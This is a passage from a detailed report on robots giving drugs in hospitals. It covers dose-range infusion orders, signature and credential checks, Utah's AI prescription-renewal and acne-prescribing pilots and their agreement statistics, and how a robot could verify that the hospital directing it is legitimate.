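| Expiry | 24 hours after signing; keep the drug running and call |
| Prescriber | Name, signature, date and time |

If the blood pressure is 58, the robot may raise the infusion from 15 to 21 mL per hour, wait five minutes and measure again. It may not change the target, add a second drug or take a larger step because the patient looks worse. Software can do this narrow job well. Joosten and colleagues randomised 38 surgical patients in *Automated closed-loop versus manually controlled norepinephrine infusion* (2021). Patients had low blood pressure for about 1% of the time when a computer adjusted the infusion, compared with about 21% when staff adjusted it by hand. But an operating theatre has an anaesthetist in the room, while a ward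 at night may not have a doctor on the same floor.

At 90 mL per hour with the pressure still low, the patient may be bleeding, and more noradrenaline is then not the right treatment. At 15 mL per hour with the pressure too high, someone has to decide whether to stop the drug. Calls at these two limits are not enough, because with steps of 0.02 every five minutes the robot could climb from the lowest dose to the highest in little more than an hour without alerting anyone. The order therefore includes the rule about doubling. The robot must also allow for false sensor readings. If someone lowers the bed and leaves the pressure sensor on its pole, the reading falls by about 7 mmHg for every 10 cm, and the robot would raise the dose unnecessarily.

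If someone weighed this patient in pounds and typed 176 into a field for kilograms, the order would still be signed, complete and within the usual limits, but the robot would calculate a range of 33 to 198 mL per hour. The patient's true dose would start at 0.11 micrograms per kg per minute and could reach 0.66, more than twice the maximum the prescriber allowed. The pump's library would not raise an alert if it used the same weight, because it would calculate a dose of no more than 0.3. The robot adjusts the rate according to blood pressure, so it would not necessarily go that high. But it could not go below 33 mL per hour, and it would not call until the rate reached 198 mL per hour, instead of 90.

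*A-0405* warns that mixing pounds and kilograms invites errors and tells hospitals to adopt one approach. A robot could also compare the recorded weight with the bed's own scale. A fixed ceiling, here 24 micrograms per minute, is another safeguard, but only if the prescriber enters it separately. If software calculates the ceiling from a wrong recorded weight, the ceiling will be wrong by the same factor.

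There is disagreement even about how much freedom nurses should have within a dose range. The Joint Commission says it aims to spare nurses from dosing decisions that conflict with their scope of practice. AONL's *Study*, from an American nursing leaders' organisation, reports on a survey of nurses about the stricter 2017 rules for these orders. The researchers concluded that the rules had created moral dilemmas and safety concerns. The Joint Commission has since allowed ranges for the starting rate. VUMC's *Initial rate ranges for titratable infusions* (2023), from a Tennessee medical centre, introduced them so that nurses could choose a starting rate to suit the patient. An experienced nurse given a rigid order that did not fit might ring the doctor or bend the rule. A robot would follow the order exactly, so it matters more that the limits are set well.

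### Standing, as-needed and spoken orders

Under a standing order, a patient may receive a drug before any doctor has considered their case. According to the Federal Register, US rules therefore require the medical staff, nursing and pharmacy to approve the order's text, which must be based on nationally recognised, evidence-based guidelines. A practitioner authenticates the order for the individual patient afterwards.

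A robot can apply a standing order if it can check every criterion. It could apply "Offer influenza vaccine to patients over 65 with no recorded allergy and no dose this season", but not "Start antibiotics when sepsis is suspected", because a person has to judge whether to suspect sepsis. Once a nurse or doctor has recorded the suspicion, the robot could start the drug without waiting for another signature, which would answer much of the objection that checks cause delay. However, letting a clinician sign after treatment carries a new risk when robots give it. A nurse who misreads a criterion treats one patient wrongly, but a fault in software shared by several robots could affect thirty patients before the morning round. A hospital could cap the number of patients the robots treat under a standing order before a clinician reviews the results.

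As-needed orders leave the timing to someone's judgment of need, as with morphine for severe pain. Hospitals already let a machine give such doses through patient-controlled analgesia. The prescriber sets the size of each dose, a minimum interval and usually an hourly limit, and the patient presses a button when in pain. Each press is both evidence of need and a new request for the drug. The button is also a safeguard, since a patient who has had too much morphine falls asleep and stops pressing. Relatives who press it out of kindness remove this protection, and patients have stopped breathing as a result. A robot would make the same mistake if it gave morphine to a sleeping patient because its software interpreted the patient's face on camera as showing pain.

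Doctors also give verbal orders, in person or by telephone. Whoever receives one must date, time and sign it (*A-0454*), and inspectors ask whether hospital policy has the receiver read it back to the prescriber (*A-0457* (2013)). Until 2012, US regulators required the prescriber to authenticate a verbal order within 48 hours, but they now leave the timing to state law (Federal Register).

A robot should not start a drug on a spoken order. It may hear "fifteen" as "fifty", and a voice is poor evidence of who is speaking, particularly now that software can imitate one. In an emergency, a nurse can take the order, read it back and enter it. A robot may stop on a spoken order, because pausing for the wrong person usually does little harm.

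### Proving who signed

The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires the prescriber or another practitioner responsible for the patient to authenticate ordinary hospital orders promptly, and leaves much of the detail to state law and hospital policy. The rules for sending pharmacies electronic prescriptions for controlled drugs, such as fentanyl, are much stricter. The US Drug Enforcement Administration's *Electronic Prescriptions for Controlled Substances (EPCS) Q&A* (2023) calls identity proofing "critical to the security" of the system.

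The requirements, in eCFR's *Electronic Prescriptions*, begin before anyone prescribes. An approved outside body confirms the prescriber's identity, or the hospital's credentialing office compares a government photo ID with the person presenting it and checks their licence and their authority to prescribe controlled drugs. It takes two people to switch on the prescriber's access. (How a machine could verify the tie between a clinician and a hospital is a larger problem.)

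An assistant may type the prescription, but the prescriber must sign it. To sign, the prescriber reviews the patient's name, the drug, the strength and the directions on the screen, and then proves their identity with two of three factors: something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a separate device that generates codes) or a biometric (such as a fingerprint). The software then signs the record digitally, and any later change to the required information cancels the prescription. An audit trail records who did what, and the software must analyse it every day. The practice or hospital must withdraw access when a prescriber loses the device, leaves or loses their registration.

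Most of these controls would suit a robot, but they do not currently cover drugs given by drip on a ward. Under DEA rules, an order for a drug that staff will give to an inpatient immediately is not a "prescription". Even for prescriptions, a pharmacy's software may in some cases rely on a data field indicating that the prescriber signed, without verifying the prescriber's digital signature. A robot should verify the digital signature, because anyone who broke into the hospital's network could fill in the field.

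A verified signature establishes who approved an order and that nobody has altered its text since. If a doctor enters an order in the wrong patient's chart, the signature will still pass verification.

### Which role could a robot fill?

A prescription for a device is separate from an order for the treatment it delivers. Many medical devices, including most infusion pumps, are labelled for sale only to a licensed practitioner or on a practitioner's order. That restriction controls who may obtain the pump, but it is not an order for any drug. With an insulin pump, the two are easy to confuse because the same doctor often prescribes the device and sets the doses.

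UK radiation law separates the roles more clearly than drug ordering does. The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017, known as IR(ME)R, apply in England, Wales and Scotland. The referrer requests an exposure, such as a chest X-ray, and supplies the clinical details. The practitioner decides whether the likely benefit justifies the radiation. The operator carries out the practical steps, such as identifying the patient, choosing the settings and making the exposure. The employer writes the procedures and decides who is entitled to fill each role, though one person may fill several.

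In a drug order, the doctor who requests an antibiotic usually also authorises it, so the roles of referrer and practitioner merge. IR(ME)R reserves both roles for registered health professionals, so a robot could be neither, and an AI that chose the treatment would be doing work the regulations assign to a registered person. The operator need not belong to a registered profession but must be a person, with adequate training and legal responsibility for each step they carry out. When a CyberKnife moves its own radiation source around a patient, the radiographers at the console are the operators and the robot is equipment.

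IR(ME)R also lets an operator authorise an exposure under written guidelines from a practitioner, much like a standing order. Software could check a request against those guidelines, but a named person would still have to authorise the exposure.

An infusion robot would fit the same scheme. It could do nearly all of an operator's work, including finding the vein and adjusting the rate, but the hospital would still have to name a trained person as the operator for each infusion. That person would need enough time and information to assess what the robot proposes before accepting it.

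## Can an AI write the prescription that a robot carries out?

In January 2026 Utah became the first US state to let software renew some patients' prescriptions, and in October it allowed another company's software to start treatment for acne. Neither scheme uses a robot. Pharmacists dispense the drugs, and patients take or apply them at home. But if software can issue an order and a machine can carry it out, a patient could receive a drug without any clinician considering whether they should have it.

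### Who may prescribe

US federal law generally lets a pharmacist dispense a prescription drug only on the prescription of "a practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug". The states decide who gets that licence. Utah has extended prescribing beyond physicians to nurse practitioners, physician assistants, psychologists and pharmacists. Prescribers of controlled drugs must also register with the DEA, and software has neither a licence nor a registration.

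Utah did not rewrite its licensing law for AI, but the Utah Legislature's *Utah Code* lets the state sign a "regulatory mitigation agreement", which allows one company to use AI, on stated conditions, despite a rule that might prevent this. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy negotiates these agreements, and the agency that regulates the profession must also sign. They can relax state rules but not federal ones.

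### How Doctronic's software renews a prescription

The first prescribing agreement was with Doctronic, a telehealth company. The terms appear in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Although the title calls it a draft, the parties signed it in October 2025.

A patient first proves their identity through an outside service and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks that the names match, then looks up the patient's latest prescription through Surescripts, a US network for prescription records. If the dose has changed, a physician takes over. Otherwise the software asks what the drug is for and whether it is working, then asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs, recent illness and blood tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it sends the pharmacy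 a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. It is not allowed to start a drug or change a dose. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports a charge of $4.

The software must pass complicated or contradictory cases to a physician. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician at any point. Each renewal carries a label that shows pharmacists it came from an AI system.

The list of permitted drugs has about 190 entries, including common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), it excludes controlled substances, injectables, short-course antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is not strict, since the list includes metformin, for which the memo describes kidney tests as relevant, and the blood thinner apixaban, for which it proposes requiring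 current laboratory results before each release. The scheme would exclude the robot's ceftriaxone infusion both as an injectable and as a short-course antibiotic.

In the agreement, Utah's Division of Professional Licensing promised not to pursue Doctronic for unlicensed practice as long as the company kept to the terms. It also promised not to enforce certain rules on unprofessional conduct against a physician whose only part in a renewal is "being the named prescriber" and who has no direct contact with the patient.

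The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* presents the physician's name as a safeguard because it puts an accountable practitioner behind every order. It also describes the licensing standards for these professionals as "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with the agreement. The standards still exist, and patients keep their right to sue, but the agency that enforces the standards has agreed not to apply some of them to a physician who only lends a name.

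### What the 91% and 97% agreement rates measure

In May 2026 the state published results from the pilot's first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician, for example because the patient needed new lab tests.

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the first physician to review the case agreed in 91% of cases where the software recommended a renewal. In the other 9%, that physician wanted more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The second physician therefore agreed with the software in about two-thirds of the cases that needed a second review.

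The 97% is a generous measure. Renewals that the first physician accepted got no second opinion, so second opinions could only raise the score. If Doctronic had required both physicians to agree, the same cases would have scored 91% at most.

Neither account gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If there had been 250 cases, 180 would have been recommended renewals, and the 91% figure would have a margin of error of about four percentage points.

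The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new drug and the software's questions did not reveal it, the physician would probably approve the renewal, and the case would count as agreement. The state has since begun an independent review.

Physicians considered 31% of the referrals they received overly cautious, which is about 9% of all requests. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That would spare some patients a wait, but the five-month results come from the software before any tuning. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy scholar, has warned that vendors can change a tool after its adoption with less scrutiny than it first received, TechTarget reports.

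An earlier progress report, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, covers about the first three months. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers who tried to trick the software had found potential weaknesses, but the state judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

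### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. They had learned of the agreement only after the service launched. Their main clinical objection was that every refill requires a fresh assessment of the dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients who don't get one may stay on the wrong treatment for months or years.

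The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that medical professionals had vetted the plan, that a physician was still approving every renewal, and that the board's role was advisory. This answers the board's objection only for the first phase. The objection is much stronger in the later phases, when patients can collect their pills before any physician has seen the case.

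The board described how refills should happen. In practice, according to the memo, doctors covering for colleagues often approve queues of requests with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can already supply a 30-day emergency refill without the prescriber. But the memo concedes that missing records matter most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic treats. A record of dispensed drugs would not show that a patient's kidneys had begun to fail. The memo recommends that Doctronic encourage patients to share their medical records or accept a free video appointment, but not require either.

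The state has since removed flecainide (a heart-rhythm drug) and butalbital (a sedative in some headache tablets) from the list. Its officials now meet regularly with a working group from the board.

Mello raises a different concern in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in and check on other problems, and easy renewals take away that opportunity. The agreement reduces this problem by limiting how many renewals a patient can have before seeing a clinician in person or by video.

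### First prescriptions for acne

Unlike Doctronic's software, Nolla Health's can start a patient on a drug. According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), patients verify their identity, give consent, answer a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles. They get a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes, and subscriptions start at $4.99 a month.

The software can choose only from preapproved treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid. It must block or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits the permission to 12 months from launch and to what Nolla described in its safety proposal.

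Published accounts disagree on how physicians review the AI's prescriptions. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes one physician approving each early prescription, then daily checks, then weekly sampling. According to the state's FAQ, two independent Utah-licensed physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage, followed by weekly review and then monthly sampling. The state's version is more likely to be right because it matches Nolla's own description, as reported by ABC News.

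The table compares Nolla's stages with those of Doctronic and of Legion Health, whose software renews psychiatric prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy publishes Legion's thresholds.

| Pilot | Physician approves before release | Physician reviews every case afterwards | Later sampling | Agreement needed to advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients; later changed to 250 prescriptions in each drug group | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month | No figure in the signed agreement |
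| Legion | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Monthly random sample | Over 98%, then over 99% |
| Nolla | First 100 patients, two physicians each | Up to 500 patients, at least weekly | At least 10% a month | At least 95% |

Doctronic's 91% agreement rate would fall below both Nolla's and Legion's thresholds, while its 97% rate would meet only Nolla's. An agreement rate therefore means little unless the regulator sets both the threshold and the counting method before the pilot starts.

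The software that starts treatment faces a lower threshold than the software that renews it, largely because of the drugs involved. A poorly chosen acne cream does less harm than a lapse in treatment for severe depression. Nolla must also have no serious adverse events before it moves on, but even with none in 100 patients, the true rate could be as high as about 3%.

Humans review less as each pilot advances. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, told the state that this makes oversight episodic instead of continuous. Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, reports that the newest pilots could eventually provide medication and care plans with no human review.

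### Does the FDA have a say?

Bressman (2026) argues in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* that Doctronic's software meets the definition of a medical device in FDA guidance. Utah and Doctronic reply that prescribing is part of the practice of medicine, which the states regulate. When Bressman wrote in April 2026, the FDA had not commented publicly on the Doctronic pilot. Law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's pilot raises the same questions, including whether the software needs FDA review before it reaches patients.

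Utah's argument does not show that the software falls outside device regulation, because a machine can be a device even when it does the work of a licensed profession. Phlebotomists draw blood under state and local rules, but Aletta still needed FDA authorisation to do the same job. Congress has exempted some software that supports clinicians from device regulation, provided that they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Doctronic might claim that exemption while a physician checks every renewal, but the claim becomes much weaker once the software sends prescriptions straight to a pharmacy.

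The state agreements do not resolve the dispute, because they leave each company responsible for any federal permission it needs. A company could comply with its agreement and still break federal law.

The U.S. Congress' *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025), or H.R. 238, would settle part of the question by letting AI qualify as a practitioner who can prescribe, but only if the state concerned authorises it and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorised it. The bill entered the House on 7 January 2025 and, according to Bressman, was still in committee in April 2026. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027.

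Even under H.R. 238, nobody would necessarily check an individual prescription. State and federal regulators would approve the AI as a prescriber, much as a doctor is licensed. Bressman prefers a licensing system designed for AI, with national standards of competence and continued monitoring. He points out that doctors once worked under a similar patchwork of local standards, until reformers standardised medical training in the early twentieth century.

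Neighbouring Nevada has much stricter rules on AI in mental health care. Its law, which the California Board of Behavioral Sciences reprints, bars companies from offering AI programmed to provide a service that would count as professional mental or behavioural health care if a person provided it. Legion's renewals of psychiatric drugs are legal in Utah under its agreement, but the same service could be unlawful in Nevada if a court counted renewing an antidepressant as mental health care. Whether a robot can lawfully act on an AI prescription may therefore depend on the state it is in.

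### The case for an AI prescriber

The strongest reason to let software prescribe is that many people struggle to reach a human prescriber. The memo cites an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. New patients can wait weeks or months for an appointment, while the software takes minutes and is available at night. It also costs less, since Doctronic charges $39 for a video visit with a physician, roughly ten times its charge for a renewal.

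Software can also be more consistent than a doctor. A tired doctor may approve a request without asking about side effects, but software can ask every time, check the patient's other drugs and log each step of its decision.

The wider health benefits are less certain. The state and Doctronic cite an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because patients don't take their drugs as prescribed. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription. His figure includes people who can't afford the drug, and a quicker renewal wouldn't help them. Easier renewals might still save many lives, but the pilot hasn't yet measured how many.

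The argument that AI prescribing would improve access is weaker for hospital inpatients, because the hospital already employs prescribers, and in urgent cases treatment can start under a standing order before one arrives. An AI prescriber would help most at night or in a small hospital with few doctors, if it could draft an order for a doctor elsewhere to approve.

### When one machine prescribes and another gives the drug

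Normally, a doctor chooses the drug, and the pharmacist and nurse who handle the order can question it. If software prescribes and a robot administers, the choice and the check may both be made by machines that read the same record.

Suppose the laboratory files one patient's kidney result under another patient's name. The prescribing software uses that result to calculate the second patient's dose of gentamicin, and the robot checks the dose against the same result and finds it correct. But the second patient's kidneys are failing, and the drug could damage them further. A nurse might have noticed that this patient's urine bag was nearly empty.

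Human checks seem to catch only a minority of prescribing errors, however, as in the Australian children's hospital, and a good software reviewer might catch more. If *e* is the share of orders that are wrong and *m* is the chance that the reviewer misses a wrong one, the share of orders that are wrong and still reach a patient is

*e* × *m*.

In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 orders are wrong. Human reviewers who catch a fifth of the errors let 16 through. Reviewing software catches nine in ten of the errors it can detect, but half the errors come from a faulty record that it shares with the prescribing system. It misses all ten of those and one of the others, so 11 get through. If the software had its own information about the patient and caught nine in ten of all the errors, only two would get through. The example shows that a second program can outperform a human check even when it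 shares a faulty record with the first, and that most of the possible gain comes from giving it separate information.

Independent review could therefore replace much of the error-catching that people do now. The reviewer would need to come from a different supplier, question the patient or take measurements itself, and have the power to stop the order. A second copy of the prescribing model would tend to make the same mistakes. Doctronic's physicians did not meet this standard, since they worked for the company and relied on its software's interview.

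New clinical proposals in Utah will now go through third-party evaluators. According to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026), the state has signed contracts with University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health to test tools and report back. These evaluators can measure how often a system errs, but they won't be there to stop a particular wrong dose.

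Software also cannot take responsibility for a decision as a prescriber does. A doctor who signs an order can be asked to justify it and may lose a licence for signing carelessly, which gives the doctor a reason to check it first. Utah's agreement with Doctronic weakens that incentive because it keeps the doctor's name on the prescription but relaxes the rules that would require the doctor to review it.

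Before an insulin pump or a noradrenaline robot adjusts a dose, a clinician has decided that the patient needs the drug. An AI prescriber that chose the drug would remove that decision. The Utah pilots do not provide evidence for letting an AI choose a drug that a robot then gives. They exclude acute care and unstable patients, and someone who collects tablets from a pharmacy has time to read the label and ask a question before taking one, whereas an infusion reaches the blood at once.

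For now, a clinician should approve any AI-written order before a robot gives the first dose. Later doses of the same drug could go ahead under that approval, with independent software checking for changes in the patient.

The robot also has to check whether this approval took place. Under Utah's scheme, a renewal carries a physician's name both in the first phase, when a physician has read the case, and in the third, when probably none has. A robot that checked only for a licensed prescriber's name would accept renewals from both phases. Doctronic already has to tell pharmacists that a renewal came from AI. An order for a robot should carry the same label in machine-readable form, with a separate field for the name of the clinician who reviewed that particular order and the time of the review. If the field is empty, the robot should wait and call someone.

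## How can a robot verify the institution it is working for?

A signed order identifies the clinician who approved a treatment, but it does not establish that the clinician may order the treatment in that building, or that the robot is in a hospital at all. Nurses seldom have to wonder about this, because they applied for the job and know the people they work with. A robot could be taken out of a hospital and the next day receive properly formatted orders from whoever bought it, stole it or broke into its network.

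### What makes a hospital a lawful place of treatment

In the United States, a hospital generally needs a state licence, and one that treats Medicare patients must also meet federal conditions. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Condition of participation* requires each of these hospitals to have an effective governing body, usually a board, that is "legally responsible for the conduct of the hospital". The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) also requires an organised medical staff, which works under bylaws approved by the governing body and is responsible for the quality of medical care. In England, providers must register with the Care Quality Commission, and running a hospital without registering is an offence.

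Clinical privileges link a particular order to the hospital's authority. According to NAMSS's *Medicare Conditions of Participation (CoPs) Specific to the Hospital Medical Staff* (2020), a summary for staff who check doctors' credentials, all care must be given by, or on the orders of, a practitioner acting within privileges granted by that hospital.

Accreditation is evidence about a hospital that is separate from its licence. Bodies such as the Joint Commission inspect hospitals, and Medicare generally accepts their approval in place of a routine government inspection. A hospital can lose its accreditation and keep its licence, so a robot should alert someone to the loss but not treat it as proof that the hospital is operating unlawfully.

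Patients also need somewhere to complain. Under its patients' rights condition, the federal regulation *42 CFR Part 482* requires hospitals to run a grievance process. A robot should reject a permission that names neither a responsible officer nor a complaints office, because an injured patient might have nobody to hold responsible.

A missing hospital licence doesn't prove that a place is operating unlawfully, however. Many US states license hospitals but not ordinary doctors' offices, and a robot like Aletta could lawfully work in such an office.

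### Forged papers and second-hand machines

It is not hard to make a place look like a clinic. In 2016 police in Florida arrested an 18-year-old with no medical licence who had opened a medical office in West Palm Beach and examined an undercover officer there.

Forged papers can fool companies that sell dangerous goods. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, tested this with radioactive material, which hospitals use to treat cancer. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), GAO investigators set up five shell companies with their own websites. They then altered images of real licences they had found online, as NJDEP's *GAO finds vulnerabilities in security of Radioactive Materials* explains. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) reports that two vendors accepted a forged licence and shipped the material, which the investigators refused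 at delivery. A draft rule that would make vendors check such licences with the issuing authority stalled in March 2024, and the NRC had taken no further action on it two years later.

A digital signature would have exposed these forgeries, because changing a single figure in a signed licence invalidates the signature. In an earlier test, in 2007, GAO investigators had obtained a genuine licence for a sham company, which a digital signature would not have exposed.

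Equipment can also outlast the clinic that had authority to use it. In 1985 a radiotherapy institute in Goiânia, Brazil, moved premises and left a treatment machine behind without telling the licensing authority. Two years later scavengers took the machine apart for scrap, and four people died from the radiation. In 2023 the security firm Rapid7 examined 13 second-hand infusion pumps and found that most still held network access details from the hospitals that had owned them. A resold robot that kept such details could pass as its former hospital's property.

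The closest parallel in health care concerns patient records. In January 2026 Epic, a medical records company, and several health providers sued Health Gorilla, a data-exchange company, and some of its clients. They alleged that the clients had obtained nearly 300,000 records by posing as providers treating patients, using shell companies and fake provider numbers (TechTarget, *Epic v. Health Gorilla*). Health Gorilla, which was responsible for vetting its clients, denies wrongdoing. One client, GuardDog, admitted in March that its business had been passing medical records to law firms, though a co-owner said days later that its services had been for treatment. In June Epic dropped its claims against another company, SelfRx, which it had accused of retrieving more than 100,000 records. SelfRx said it did not know who had taken them (Olsen, 2026, *Epic dismisses claims against SelfRx in medical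 record misuse lawsuit*). If so, somebody else may have been using its access.

These networks relied on an intermediary to vet each member and on the members to state their purpose honestly. A robot that checked credentials would also rely on both.

### A chain of signatures

A signer makes a digital signature with a private key that nobody else holds, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. A digital credential is a digitally signed statement about a person, institution or device.

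The infusion robot would start with a short stored list of public keys belonging to licensing bodies it trusts. It would use one of them to verify the hospital's credential, which contains the hospital's public key. It would then use the hospital's key to verify two statements signed by the hospital, one about the doctor's privileges and one about the robot itself. The statement about the doctor contains the doctor's public key, which the robot would use to verify the order.

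| Signature | What it proves | What should end it |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing body signs the hospital's credential | The body recognised this legal entity, at this address, for these services | The licence lapses or the body suspends it |
| Hospital signs the doctor's privileges | The hospital lets this doctor order these treatments here | The doctor leaves or loses the privileges |
| Hospital signs the robot's permission | The hospital accepts this serial number and software version for this task, on these wards, under a named officer | The hospital sells or moves the robot, or somebody changes its software |
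| Doctor signs the order | The holder of the doctor's key approved this text for this patient | The order expires or a clinician cancels it |

The robot also has to check that each permission falls within the one above it. If the hospital's licence doesn't cover surgery, the hospital's signature on a surgeon's privileges shouldn't count, even if it is genuine.

The robot must also establish where it is. It could send the hospital's system a random number to sign, and a valid signature would prove that the system holding the hospital's key had just replied. But a thief with access to that system could relay the reply over the internet to a stolen robot elsewhere. Ward beacons that respond only at short range would make this harder. So would storing the robot's keys in a tamper-resistant chip, though someone with enough time and physical access to the robot might still replace the software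 that runs the checks. Credentials protect better against mistakes, careless resale and ordinary fraud than against a skilled thief.

### How the drug trade checks its customers

Drug suppliers already have to verify the institutions they deal with. The US Drug Supply Chain Security Act requires drug makers, wholesalers and pharmacies to deal only with authorised trading partners. A pharmacy is authorised if it has a valid state licence. FDA's *Check Licensure of Wholesale Drug Distributors and Third-Party Logistics Providers* describes how to check a distributor manually, using the state's licensing website and a federal database.

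An industry body has designed an automated version for companies that have never dealt with each other, set out in Partnership for DSCSA Governance's *Foundational Blueprint for 2023 Interoperability* (2026). An approved issuer confirms a company's identity, looks up its licence and signs a credential for each. The company's software attaches the licence credential when it asks another company to verify a drug package. The recipient's software then checks that:

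- the presentation of the credential has not timed out;
- the company signed the presentation;
- the issuer signed the credential;
- the issue date is not in the future;
- the credential has not expired;
- the issuer has not revoked it;
- nobody has altered it.

These checks can be fast enough not to noticeably delay an urgent infusion. A pilot described by the Center for Supply Chain Studies (2020) aimed to keep the entire exchange within the industry's limit of one second.

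In this design, the issuer signs credentials based on state licensing bodies' public records, so the licensing bodies don't have to sign anything. Hospitals could set up a similar chain for robots without waiting for every state to issue digital licences, but an impostor can try to fool the issuer. The Open Credentialing Initiative, which publishes the technical specifications, considers it relatively simple to find out a company's status but harder to make sure that the credential goes to the right company.

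States describe licence status in different words, so the Partnership for DSCSA Governance had to agree on which ones count as active. It warns that a "non-active" result means only that an issuer will not vouch for the company, which may still have authority. Veterans' hospitals, military services and federal prisons may need no state licence, so a robot that required one could refuse to treat their patients. The design gives these institutions a separate credential.

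Few companies wanted to use the system at first. NABP's *An Interoperable Pathway to DSCSA Authentication and Credentialing* reports a survey in which only three of 41 organisations planned to require a digital credential from trading partners. NABP, the association of state pharmacy boards, was offering its own network and opposed making credentials compulsory, partly because of the cost to small pharmacies. The 2026 edition of the Partnership's design still lets companies look up licences and contact each other directly. A small clinic with a robot would probably need a similar fallback, with a named person checking the licence and signing for the result.

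The DEA has a stricter system for businesses that order the most tightly controlled drugs, such as fentanyl, from suppliers. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a buyer needs a separate certificate for each registered location, and each certificate covers only the drug classes that the location's registration allows. The supplier's software must check the signature, the registration number, the revocation list and the drugs ordered. If any check fails, the Code's *Requirements for systems used to process digitally signed orders* requires the software to prevent anyone from bypassing the result and filling the order.

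A robot's permission should likewise cover only one location. If a hospital group moves the robot to a sister hospital across town, somebody there should have to sign for it before it treats anyone.

### Expiry, revocation and lost connections

Certificate expiry dates deal with slow changes. A DEA certificate expires with the registration behind it, and the issuer warns the holder 45 days ahead. The warning matters because a forgotten expiry date can shut down a working system. In December 2018, an expired certificate in Ericsson software cut off mobile data for millions of O2 customers in the UK for most of a day.

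Sudden changes require revocation, which depends on somebody reporting the change. The eCFR requires the holder of a stolen key to report it within 24 hours of confirming the theft. A business must report within six hours when a person with delegated authority to sign orders leaves. Suppliers may keep using a downloaded revocation list until it expires. If a hospital copied the six-hour rule and its lists lasted 24 hours, a dismissed doctor's signature could still work for 30 hours, plus the time the issuer took to update the list. A hospital can shorten this delay inside its own network by withdrawing the doctor's access at the moment of dismissal.

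Checking whether a credential has been revoked can reveal information. W3C's *Bitstring Status List v1.0* (2025), a web standard, warns that if each credential has its own status address, the issuer can see who checks it and when. For example, an outside issuer could use a robot's queries to work out when an addiction clinic was treating patients. Under the standard, the robot instead downloads one list covering many credentials and looks up the entry it needs. Another solution is to issue credentials that last only a few hours and never need revoking, but EBSI's *Choosing a Credential Status Strategy*, European guidance on credentials, points out that the issuer and the holder must then both be online.

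When the network fails, the robot can still verify signatures with its stored keys, but it can't find out what anyone has revoked since its last download. What it may do then should depend on the treatment:

- It should continue an infusion that is already running, because stopping a drug such as noradrenaline could kill the patient.
- It could start an urgent dose with a list a few hours old if a nurse at the bedside confirms the order.
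- It shouldn't begin a procedure that can wait, or accept a new doctor, new software or a new owner.

A thief would want to keep a stolen robot offline so that it never received notice of the theft. The robot's permission to act on patients should therefore expire after a fixed period, perhaps a day, without contact with the hospital's system.

### ARC's permission for one robot, one task and one site

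In September 2026, Eide and Holt proposed in *ARC* that site-specific permission apply to robots of all kinds. They recommend certification and permission schemes devised by their own company, Wybe Labs, which would presumably benefit if hospitals adopted them.

ARC has three layers. A laboratory tests whether the robot's AI model respects physical safety limits, an independent body assesses the complete robot, and the site operator and a named person then authorise it to work. Each authorisation, or "grant", covers one robot, one class of task and one site. A grant for delivering meals in a care home would not cover lifting residents there or delivering meals in a private house. Robots that learn on the job have lower limits on their autonomy because their behaviour may change after testing. Any injury that needs treatment automatically revokes the grant.

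ARC also limits what a robot may do in each kind of human contact. For clinical actions it allows only "assisted execution", in which health staff perform the action under continuous supervision and the robot is at most their instrument. This would rule out the use the FDA authorised for Aletta, which draws blood by itself while one phlebotomist oversees up to three machines.

The FDA has the better evidence on this point. Researchers have tested Aletta on more than 1,600 arms, whereas Eide and Holt support ARC's ceiling on clinical work with a 2022 study of how older people perceive social robots, which is weak evidence for a rule about needles. But the FDA did not ask whether a particular clinic had trained its staff or could respond to an alarm. A hospital could sensibly adopt ARC's site-specific grants without the ceiling.

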